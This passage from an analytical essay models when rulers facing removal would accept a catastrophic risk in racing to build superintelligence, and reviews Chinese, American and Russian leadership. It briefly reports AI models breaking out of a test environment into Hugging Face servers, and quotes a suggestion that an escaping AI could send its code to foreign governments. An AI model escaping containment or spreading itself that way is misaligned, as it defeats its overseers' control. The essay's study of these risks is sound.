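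Bostrom allows for some of this reluctance. He notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, and in his more cautious models each extra year is worth less than the one before. A simple version values *L* remaining years at *L*<sup>0.74</sup>. Someone with those preferences would refuse the coin toss, because they would want about a 60% chance of success before trying to double their remaining life. But with 40 years left, the same person would accept a 93% risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years, and with 12 left they would accept 97%.

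So a dislike of risk can't fully explain why people refuse. For that alone to make someone with 40 years left turn down even a 10% risk, they would have to think 1,400 years was at most 11% better than 40. Most people who refuse must either care about something the model omits, such as their children or the survival of humanity, or not believe they would get the 1,400 years.

Bostrom can fairly reply that he is working out what follows from one point of view, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. That reply is weaker when the question is what a country should do, because the things he leaves out matter to its citizens. The model may be more useful for describing a selfish ruler than for advising a government, because some dictators may care as narrowly about their own years of life as it assumes, though most people don't.

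Even selfish old people may be less willing to take risks than the arithmetic suggests. Bostrom cites a study in which hospital patients aged 80 and over said how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most, and those still alive a year later were willing to give up even less. This shows, as he argues, that old people value more life. It also suggests that they are reluctant to give up the time they have, and a ruler with 12 comfortable years left might be too.

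## When would a ruler accept an AI gamble that the nation would reject?

A ruler who gambles on superintelligence risks losing power as well as years of life. Some rulers' hold on power is so insecure that they have much less to lose than the people they govern. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much this could raise the highest risk a ruler would accept.

### The nation's limit and the ruler's

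Suppose a government can build superintelligence now or leave things as they are. If it builds, there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe that kills everyone, which is worth 0 to the ruler and the citizens alike. Otherwise the project succeeds. Life as it is now is worth 1 to the nation, and success is worth *B*. Building raises the nation's average result if (1 − *q*) × *B* is greater than 1, or

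*q* < 1 − 1/*B*.

The ruler's position is uncertain even without AI. The ruler keeps power with probability *r*, which is worth 1, and otherwise suffers a fate after removal worth *f*. On average, that comes to

*V* = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *f*.

Suppose success would make the ruler's power safe, and let *B* now stand for what success is worth to the ruler. The ruler gains from building if

*q* < 1 − *V*/*B*.

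A 1 can stand for different things for the ruler and the nation, because each compares only its own prospects with and without AI.

| | Chance of keeping power without AI | Value of leaving things as they are | Value of success | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | – | 1 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Secure ruler (*f* = 0.2) | 95% | 0.96 | 1.25 | 23% |
| Endangered ruler (*f* = 0.2) | 30% | 0.44 | 1.25 | 65% |
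| Secure ruler who gains only safety in office (*f* = 0.2) | 95% | 0.96 | 1 | 4% |

At a 40% risk, building would lower the nation's average from 1 to 0.75 but raise the endangered ruler's from 0.44 to 0.75. The secure ruler's risk limit is only three percentage points above the nation's, so being a ruler makes little difference by itself.

In the last row, success only removes the ruler's 5% chance of losing office. That justifies very little risk, so this ruler would block some projects that citizens should want. If the ruler also feared that engineers could turn the system against him or her, success might be worth less than 0.96. The ruler would then refuse to build even with no risk of catastrophe.

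A secure ruler would reach the endangered ruler's limit only if success were worth about 2.7 times as much as safe power. Probably the only private gain worth that much to a ruler is a much longer life. If citizens could have the longer life too, making success worth 2.7 to them as well, their limit would be 63%.

Many real autocrats probably fall between the two rulers in the table. For an autocrat who took power irregularly, the limit is 33%, assuming Goemans's figure of a 21% risk of irregular removal over five years and no other way of losing office.

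Superintelligence also has to arrive before the coup. The 65% limit assumes that the endangered ruler can launch at once. Suppose instead that the project takes years and that a successor would finish it if the ruler fell. If the ruler has a 50% chance of staying in power until the launch, the limit drops to 39%. If all the danger comes before the launch, the ruler's chance of lasting that long is only 30%, and the limit drops to 15%, which is below the nation's. A ruler who expects a coup this year would gain little from a ten-year research programme, so the temptation should be greatest when a launch is close.

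### Why an AI catastrophe is not like a lost war

An AI catastrophe, unlike a lost war, would take away whatever life after office would have been worth to the ruler. The next table compares the two gambles for a ruler with a 30% chance of keeping power. Success is worth 1.25 in both gambles, and a ruler defeated in war meets the same fate as one removed in any other way.

| Fate after removal | Highest acceptable chance of losing the war | Highest acceptable risk of an AI catastrophe |
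|---|---|---|
| Comfortable retirement (*f* = 0.8) | 87% | 31% |
| Prison or harsh exile (*f* = 0.2) | 77% | 65% |
| Death (*f* = 0) | 76% | 76% |

A leader with a comfortable retirement ahead would fight a war with little hope of winning, since losing is hardly worse for the leader personally than settling, but would be only somewhat more reckless than the nation about AI. An AI catastrophe adds little to a ruler's personal losses only if removal from office already means death or something close to it.

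That narrows the group of rulers to worry about. Goemans found that most leaders who leave office by the rules go unpunished, so an elected leader heading for defeat usually has a lot to lose from a gamble. Most leaders who are removed irregularly at least survive, although a ruler may reasonably fear being one of those who don't.

The model also assumes that the ruler sees no difference between dying alone and dying with everyone else. A ruler who thinks the end of humanity is worse than their own death would put the catastrophe below 0. The catastrophe would have to be worth −2.8 to bring the endangered ruler's limit down to 20%. The deaths of everyone else would then matter to the ruler nearly three times as much as the difference between safe power and death, which doesn't seem like a lot for someone with grandchildren. Citizens who felt the same way would have a lower limit too.

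All these limits are high compared with what people say when they consider the question directly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a limit to one AI release at a time, because the risks add up. Taking a 2% risk 35 times gives a better than even chance of extinction. A ruler who accepted a 10% risk with each new system would have run a total risk of 65% after ten of them, without ever having decided to accept a risk that high.

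### Rulers who don't believe in the danger

A ruler can make the same choice without any private motive. Suppose the real risk is 30%, and a ruler who wants only what is best for the nation believes it is 5%. The ruler will build, because 5% is below the nation's limit of 20%.

A ruler could easily make this kind of mistake by believing in the power of superintelligence but not in its danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence and experience of it, but a leader who dismissed it completely would have no reason to race for it. Behrens, Alfour and Miotti find both beliefs among experts. Some hold what they call the dominance doctrine, that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise its opponents'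 defences easily. Others hold the extinction doctrine, that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence and die out or lose power permanently. A ruler who listened only to the first group would want to win the race and see no reason to slow down.

It may be hard to stay in that position for long. In the comments on the forum essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), its author says most government decision-makers aren't taking life extension into account. A commenter replies that they will start to at about the same time as they start thinking about extinction, since both follow fairly obviously from taking superintelligence seriously.

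Better evidence should stop a ruler who is merely mistaken about the risk of building an AI, but an endangered ruler could accept that the risk is 30% and build it anyway. As in war, a ruler can also be both mistaken and gambling.

Fear of a catastrophe can make a leader rush to launch AI first. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a leader who thinks their own engineers are more careful than a rival's. If the leader puts the chance of a safe launch at 90% for their own project and 70% for the rival's, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, launching first seems to be worth an extra 20. This "saviour premium", as Tan calls it, grows with the size of the loss, so the leaders who fear catastrophe most can have the strongest reason to go first.

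### Agreements that suit nations but not their rulers

Most models of an AI race treat each state as one actor, and many give reasons for hope about cooperation. A common question is whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too.

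According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the race becomes a trust dilemma once the risk of catastrophe exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe, which is also the nation's highest acceptable risk in the model above. It is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

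Because the ruler's limit differs from the nation's, the two can be in different games. Suppose two states are evenly matched. Coming second is worth 0.9 to the nation, which would lose some influence, and 0.2 to the endangered ruler, who would fall from power.

| Risk of catastrophe | Nation | Endangered ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Wants both sides to pause, but would cheat | Wants both sides to build |
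| 30% | Would keep an agreement if the rival did | Wants both sides to build |
| 50% | Would keep an agreement if the rival did | Wants both sides to pause, but would cheat |
| 70% | Would keep an agreement if the rival did | Would keep an agreement if the rival did |

At a 30% risk, two nations would need only enough trust to keep a treaty. But this ruler wouldn't want the treaty, because an even chance of winning the race is better than the ruler's prospects at home.

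Katzke and Futerman argue that the AI race is a trust dilemma for states that put their own survival first. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will do the same, which is why they think inspections wouldn't need to be perfect. But the required chance rises if a ruler places a lower value on both states holding back. If that value were 3, the ruler would need to see a better than even chance that the rival was holding back. If it were less than 2, the ruler would race even if inspections proved that the rival had stopped.

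They also describe a situation in which a state should build a superintelligence. In it, the United States is about to finish one and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. If the United States stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. A state that treats domination by a rival as no better than extinction will build, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance.

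This caps the state's loss just as the threat of execution caps a ruler's. Citizens may not see it that way. If China could control its system, and success would only preserve life as it is, citizens would be better off stopping if life under Chinese domination were worth more than half as much as life now. Domination and extinction are closer to equally bad for the ruler, because a defeated country's citizens usually survive and its ruler may not. By contrast, Katzke and Futerman report that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

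Ordinary people can share the ruler's ranking of outcomes. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the Cold War attitude of "better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. If most citizens agreed with those officials, the nation would accept the same gamble as its ruler.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion to Katzke and Futerman by a different route. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be at least as good as the most competent humans at all cognitive work. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume, and change one at a time:

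| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers.

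Each change is less convincing for an endangered ruler than for a nation. The risks they count include preventive war, a takeover by misaligned AI, and someone using a perfectly obedient AI to seize control of the world, but the ruler gains from the last of these if the ruler is the one who seizes control. They doubt that the winner could dominate, because rivals can steal a leading system or stay close behind it. But a ruler who wants protection from disloyal officers only needs better AI than the officers have, which doesn't require leading the world. Cooperation allows more time to make AI safe, but an endangered ruler may not be in office long enough to benefit.

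Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in no actor's self-interest, and some of their reasoning applies fully to rulers. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it, and a ruler would die in the resulting catastrophe like anyone else. The conclusion seems right for a secure ruler who has little to gain from AI at home. But they define the question in terms of national self-interest, and their argument doesn't show that the conclusion holds for a ruler who expects to be killed.

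### Four strategic worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest would lead two states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each state either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

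A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so when *W* is 1 the winner takes everything. The harm from a catastrophe is *C*, measured against the value of a safe win, and *C* can be greater than 1. Racing makes a state more likely to win. If two states are evenly matched and fairly sure of what it takes to build superintelligence, racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

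Depending on *C* and on how far ahead one state is, the two can be in any of four strategic worlds. For a winner-takes-all race, the formulas give these ranges:

| World | What the states do | *C* if evenly matched | *C* if one state has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Subversion | The leading state pauses and the other races | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 |
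| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

Subversion looks like gambling for resurrection by a whole state. The trailing state has a 10% chance of winning if both pause, and racing raises that chance to 33%.

*C* is lower for an endangered ruler than for the nation. In a winner-takes-all race, *C* is the drop in payoff from second place to catastrophe divided by the drop from victory to second place. For the nation in the earlier example, victory is worth 1.25, second place 0.9 and catastrophe 0, so *C* is 0.9/0.35, or about 2.6. For the endangered ruler, second place is worth only 0.2, so *C* is 0.2/1.05, or about 0.2. Catastrophe would be only slightly worse for this ruler than a rival's victory, while winning would be far better. Two evenly matched nations with these payoffs would be in the Trust world,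 while two such rulers would be in Preemption. A ruler who could stay in office after a rival's victory would have a *C* much closer to the nation's.

One endangered ruler is enough to start a race between evenly matched states. That ruler races whatever the other state does. The other state, with a *C* of 2.6, would pause only if its rival did, so it races too. Pausing alone would cut its risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, and it would probably lose. Such a race becomes more likely with more than two contenders. Rendall and colleagues point out that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone. If five rulers were able to build superintelligence and each had a 10% chance of being in such danger, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them was.

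The result depends partly on how uncertain the technology is. If the uncertainty doubles, the Trust world begins at a *C* of 0.8 and Safe Harmony at 2.2. The endangered ruler still races, but the other nation now pauses because racing adds less to its chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat nations as rational actors, and that a governing party also plays its own game to stay in power. Their model also makes a moratorium look worse to an endangered ruler than it might be, because it assumes that when both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, though safely. An evenly matched ruler who agrees to pause still has a 50% chance of coming second. A treaty that kept both sides from building superintelligence would remove that risk, but the ruler could still lose power at home.

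Roussel and colleagues are hopeful because they think people increasingly see losing control of AI as dangerous. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration at Britain's AI safety summit that year. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. But the letter and the poll reflect the views of researchers and the public, not of rulers. Warnings can persuade a ruler that catastrophe is likelier, but they can't make losing power less dangerous for that ruler.

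### When the rival will build anyway

Nations and rulers may agree more than these examples suggest if both are certain that a rival will build superintelligence. Tan shows why with a model in which two states compete to launch first. Suppose that launching costs 1, the winner's prize is worth 3, and there is a 20% risk of a catastrophe that costs each side 20, whoever launches. Launching first is worth −2.6 on average (80% of 3, less 20% of 20, less 1), while letting the rival launch first is worth −4. Each state therefore tries to launch first, although both would do better if nobody launched, which is worth 0.

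Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change the decision, because it lowers both figures by 36. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so it has more reason to wait if war would be more destructive. He calls the range in which states launch despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

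In such a race, neither the ruler nor the citizens can avoid the risk of catastrophe by waiting, so it no longer matters that an endangered ruler has less to lose from one. The choice depends only on the difference between coming first and coming second. That difference is larger for a ruler who would fall after a rival's victory, but the nation might also choose to launch.

All of this depends on the rival being certain to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a state should race in that case, because they consider it unrealistic. They argue that no state is bound to race, and that when one state races, the other becomes more likely to do the same. Rulers who want to build for private reasons therefore have a motive to describe the rival as unstoppable, since that belief is the most likely to persuade the nation to agree with them.

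The same reasoning can apply to people far below the ruler. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes an engineer who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone but that their own work barely affects the odds. The engineer gets a large salary, the attention of important people, and perhaps a share of the power if the company wins. The catastrophe is about equally likely whether the engineer stays or resigns, so it cancels out of the decision, as it does in Tan's model. A head of government can't reason this way unless the rival is certain to build, because a ruler's decision to stop could greatly reduce the risk.

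## Do today's leaders seem willing to take such a gamble?

A leader gambling for resurrection with AI would expect to lose power, believe that superintelligence could prevent that, know that it might end in catastrophe, and build it anyway. No current leader clearly fits that description. Xi Jinping's government acknowledges the danger, but Xi seems secure in power. Donald Trump wants to win an AI race but mostly dismisses the danger. Vladimir Putin may have the strongest personal motive of the three, but Russia probably can't build superintelligence.

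### China's warnings

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, it could develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

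The warning may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down. 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a fair and reasonable global AI governance system together"), an excerpt on the journal's website, proposes remedies including red lines that nobody may cross and room for industry to experiment. Countries would start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health, which seems a slow way to deal with a threat to human survival. Qing Yuan also blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, so the essay is partly an argument about who should write the rules.

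An earlier *Qiushi* commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), makes the same argument. It discusses an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong treats loss of control as a real risk but writes that refusing to develop AI is never the answer. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such a law could restrain a race or merely regulate products while the race continues, depending on what it requires of the most advanced developers.

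Chinese officials also see AI as a danger to the regime. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political system (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI"), describes China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the need to preserve party control. This fear is some evidence against the idea that Xi hopes AI will rescue him, though the party could fear AI in other people's hands and still want it for itself.

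### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They find less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and no obvious sign in China's public statements or actions that it is trying to beat the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race was constructed almost entirely by people linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies that treat China as a threat. If so, American policy may be diverging from the national interest more because of companies' private interests than the president's.

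A government with a secret project would also look calm in public. Chinese companies speak more openly than the state. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. jacquesthibs reports that another developer, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", but suspects that most Chinese firms take human-level AI seriously and superintelligence much less so. Xi could therefore take the same gamble without ordering a race, by letting companies continue.

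A state that won't stop alone may still stop if its rival does, so Beijing's refusal to slow down doesn't prove that it is racing, though it is often taken as proof. China's public statements don't settle whether it would stop if America did. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Many of the people who have defended American strategy to him this way began by admitting that they weren't experts on China.

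### How secure is Xi?

Xi looks like an entrenched ruler. He removed the presidency's two-term limit in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022. By late 2025 he had named no successor, so discontented officials had nobody to gather around. A ruler this secure has little more reason than his country does to risk catastrophe, unless he wants something besides staying in power, such as the longer life he discussed with Putin.

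Outsiders could be wrong about how secure Xi is. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. Xi may have been able to remove them because he is so strong, or he may have needed to because he didn't trust them. Khrushchev also looked secure to most foreigners until his colleagues dismissed him.

Xi's successor could have a stronger motive to gamble than Xi has now. Xi is 73, and without an agreed heir, his death or illness could start a struggle among people who fear prison if they lose. The winner might take over a far more capable AI industry while still unsure of the army's loyalty. Valenzuela Correa and Smith found that new autocrats are not usually reckless, but few of those they studied could have hoped that a new technology would protect them from their own officers.

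### What Trump says about winning

Trump has been much keener on a race. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he declared (quoted in Rendall et al.). At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and rejected any global scheme to control it (Walker 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He compared warnings that AI will kill everyone to the "hoax" of climate change, though he also said "we have to be careful".

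His use of the word "superintelligence" is poor evidence of what he wants to build. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so when he promises to encourage super intelligence, he may mean chatbots and data centres. Walker could not establish whether he meant the term in its older sense.

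If Trump believes what he says about the danger, he isn't knowingly gambling with everyone's lives, and is closer to the leader who sees the possible gain but not the risk. Rendall and colleagues also cite a September New York Times report that Trump said a smart president was all it would take to rein in AI. Someone who believes that would see little need for a treaty or a pause. Rendall and colleagues add that his administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

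Trump's policy is less consistent than his slogans. By October 2026 the United States had repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it wasn't always racing. Trump also signed an order setting up voluntary evaluations of the most advanced models and early government access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In late September he and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

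Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warns that regulation could hamper innovation. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said a day later that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and he has also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, said the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. None of this would stop either country from building superintelligence, but it suggests that Trump's views on the danger can change.

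### What does an American president have to lose?

The US Constitution doesn't let Trump win a third election, and his term ends in January 2029. Winning an AI race can't lawfully keep him in office, so gambling on one wouldn't be gambling for resurrection in the strict sense. He might still want a friendly successor, given his criminal cases. A New York jury convicted him of 34 felonies in 2024, though the judge imposed no punishment. Federal prosecutors ended two other cases after he won that year's election, because the Justice Department does not prosecute sitting presidents.

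Leaving office could expose the US president to new charges, but he would be far safer than most rulers who fall in a coup. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity for official acts, and a later president could pardon him for federal crimes. He therefore has a lot to lose in a catastrophe. An AI-enabled seizure of power would change his incentives by letting him stay in office past the term limit. But wanting to win a race against China is not evidence that he plans to seize power.

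Electoral survival doesn't explain Trump's enthusiasm for AI well either. Before the midterm elections in November, advisers warned that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans, according to Walker, and Trump carried on anyway. He may have expected an AI boom to help the economy, or believed in the technology. He might also want a place in history, since he called AI bigger than the industrial revolution, but an ordinary enthusiast would say the same thing.

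### What do citizens want?

Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban and employs two of the paper's authors, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports it. At first, this looks like the gap between ruler and nation that the theory predicts.

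The poll doesn't measure the highest risk people would accept, though. "Demonstrably safe" could mean a risk of 1% or of one in a million, and people might answer differently if told that China would build superintelligence first. Fear of extinction also isn't the only reason to want a delay. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, while about 60% supported a six-month pause in AI development. Some supporters of a pause presumably worried more about jobs or misinformation.

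A president can also disagree with most voters without having a selfish reason. Trump may think voters underestimate China, or he may listen more to companies than to polls. To show that his personal stakes explain the disagreement, we would need to know that he would choose differently if those stakes changed. In China and Russia, it is hard to measure even whether the public disagrees with its leaders, because people have reason to be careful about criticising government policy to a pollster.

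### Motive without means

Putin fits the theory's description of an endangered ruler better than Xi or Trump does. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in 2023, which makes exile unattractive, and a few months later a mercenary army marched towards Moscow. He is in his seventies and wants people to live longer. But he has survived the mutiny and years of war, and constitutional changes allow him to remain president until 2036, so he may feel fairly safe as long as he stays in office.

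Russia is weak in computing. Western export controls have restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022, and many of its technology workers have left. Roussel and colleagues include only two states in their model because computing power and talent are so concentrated. According to World Bank figures cited by Qing Yuan, a few developed countries hold 87% of large AI models and receive 91% of the industry's venture capital. A frightened ruler of a poor country has even less chance than Putin of building superintelligence alone. The Gulf monarchies can afford enormous data centres, but their rulers look fairly secure and depend on American chips.

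Rulers with a motive to gamble on superintelligence may not always lack the means. Chinese developers already publish models that anyone can download and modify (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). These models could help a ruler watch dissidents, but downloading them wouldn't enable the ruler to build superintelligence. In the long run, Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. They also quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI trying to escape control could send its code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", which would include those led by endangered rulers.

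### What would count as evidence?

Public statements reveal little about private beliefs, because a cautious leader and a gambling one have reason to say the same things. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a ruler is gambling for private reasons, and that 80% of such rulers would publicly call for AI to stay under human control, compared with 90% of other rulers. If the ruler makes that call, the chance falls only to 9%. Now suppose instead that the ruler abandons a workable inspection agreement just as a coup begins to look likely, which 40% of gamblers but only 5% of other rulers would do. Starting again from 10%, the chance rises to 47%. Choices that involve a sacrifice can therefore be better evidence than speeches.

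The timing of those choices would be especially informative. If a leader sped up an AI project when their position at home worsened, with no change in what rivals were doing or in the estimated risk, that would support the hypothesis. So would hiding a frightening safety assessment from colleagues, or having engineers make the system loyal to the leader personally instead of to the office. If a leader accepted inspections during a domestic crisis, or a secure successor with the same information kept the same policy, that would count against it.

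Leaders' responses to accidents could reveal whether they are gambling or have misjudged the danger, because a convincing demonstration should slow down only those who had underestimated it. The Hugging Face break-in was a mild test of this. About two months later, Trump and Xi agreed on their channel for AI incidents, but Trump had called the warnings a hoax only days before, and neither government stopped development.

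Better evidence of what leaders believed may take decades to emerge, as it did for Argentina's junta.

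## What could stop a ruler who wants to gamble?

A ruler's close colleagues are often best placed to stop him, as when members of the junta voted down an invasion of the Falklands in 1978. Some of them would keep their posts if the ruler fell from power, but they would die with everyone else in an AI catastrophe, so they may have more to lose from the gamble than the ruler does.

### Would the inner circle refuse?

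The endangered ruler from the earlier model has a 30% chance of keeping power, expects a fate worth 0.2 if removed, and would accept up to a 65% risk of catastrophe. Suppose three officials keep their posts, worth 1, as long as the ruler stays, and also value success at 1.25. The risk they would accept then depends on how a successor would treat them.

| | Chance of keeping the post under a successor | Value of losing the post | Highest acceptable risk |
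|---|---|---|---|
| General with loyal troops | 70% | 0.5 | 28% |
| Minister who is easy to replace | 10% | 0.5 | 45% |
| Chief of the secret police | None | 0.2 | 65% |

At a 40% risk, the general would want to stop the project, but the minister and the police chief would support it. Rulers stay in power partly by choosing supporters who can't expect a position under anyone else, and those supporters share the ruler's reasons to gamble. A personalist ruler may therefore hear fewer objections than the leader of a party or junta.

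Loyal supporters might still object if they thought carefully about what would happen to them if the gamble succeeded. A ruler with a robot army no longer needs a police chief, and can't credibly promise beforehand to keep one on. If the chief expects only a pension worth 0.6, the chief's limit falls from 65% to 27%.

The general may also want the ruler stopped but be unwilling to join a coup. Suppose the general needs five colleagues, each has a 10% chance of informing on the plot, and discovery means death. The plot then has a 41% chance of exposure. Even if a plot that stayed secret were certain to succeed, the general would gain from joining only if letting the ruler build carried more than a 53% risk of catastrophe. If the risk were between 28% and 53%, the general would want the ruler stopped but would do better to leave the coup to others.

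AI could widen that gap. If software that reads messages and tracks movements raised the chance of discovery to 30% for each colleague, the general would join only when the risk was above 87%. Such software is far easier to build than superintelligence, so a ruler would probably get it first.

A ruler can also keep the facts from people who might act on them. In an AI project, engineers see the test results, but generals command the troops. If the ruler keeps the two groups apart, as Saddam Hussein did with his officers, neither has both the information and the force that a plot needs.

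### Why engineers matter

Engineers can hinder a project without seizing power, by insisting on repeating a test, working slowly, or leaving. A ruler can punish them but may struggle to replace them with people chosen for loyalty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even a secret American project would have to employ many Chinese nationals, because they make up so many of the top researchers.

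Engineers face a version of the generals' problem, because one engineer's resignation would probably change little. They may also lose their influence when it matters most. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. A ruler with that system would need very few human researchers, so engineers who wanted to refuse would have to do so before AI took over the research.

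### A safer way out

Another approach is to give the ruler less reason to gamble. If the value of the ruler's fate after removal rose from 0.2 (prison or harsh exile) to 0.8 (a comfortable retirement), the highest risk an endangered ruler would accept would fall from about 65% to 31%, still above the 20% the nation would accept. This remedy suits AI better than war, because in war the promise of a safe retirement even after defeat could encourage a last offensive.

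But the ruler has to believe the promise. A ruler who sees only an even chance that others will keep it would still accept a 48% risk. Exile has often made such promises believable. Political Violence at a Glance's *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (2017) counts 52 countries that have hosted at least one ousted dictator. In 1986 the United States flew Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines to Hawaii, and French and American diplomats persuaded Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to leave for France.

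Since Pinochet's arrest, rulers with a record of mass killing have been much less willing to go into exile. Krcmaric notes that Muammar Gaddafi fought to the death in 2011 although several states had offered him sanctuary. But exile hasn't disappeared. In OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*, Krcmaric listed Syria's Bashar al-Assad among the rulers who preferred to cling to power, but Assad fled to Russia in December 2024. Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh had fled to India in August 2024, when an uprising ended her 15-year rule (*Ex-Bangladesh PM Hasina to return home despite 'threat of death'* (2026)). A Bangladeshi court has since sentenced her to death for crimes against humanity. In November 2026 she was still in India and asking to go home, and Bangladesh's government warned that she could return only in handcuffs (*Bangladesh ex-PM Hasina asks Dhaka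 for December 16 return* (2026)).

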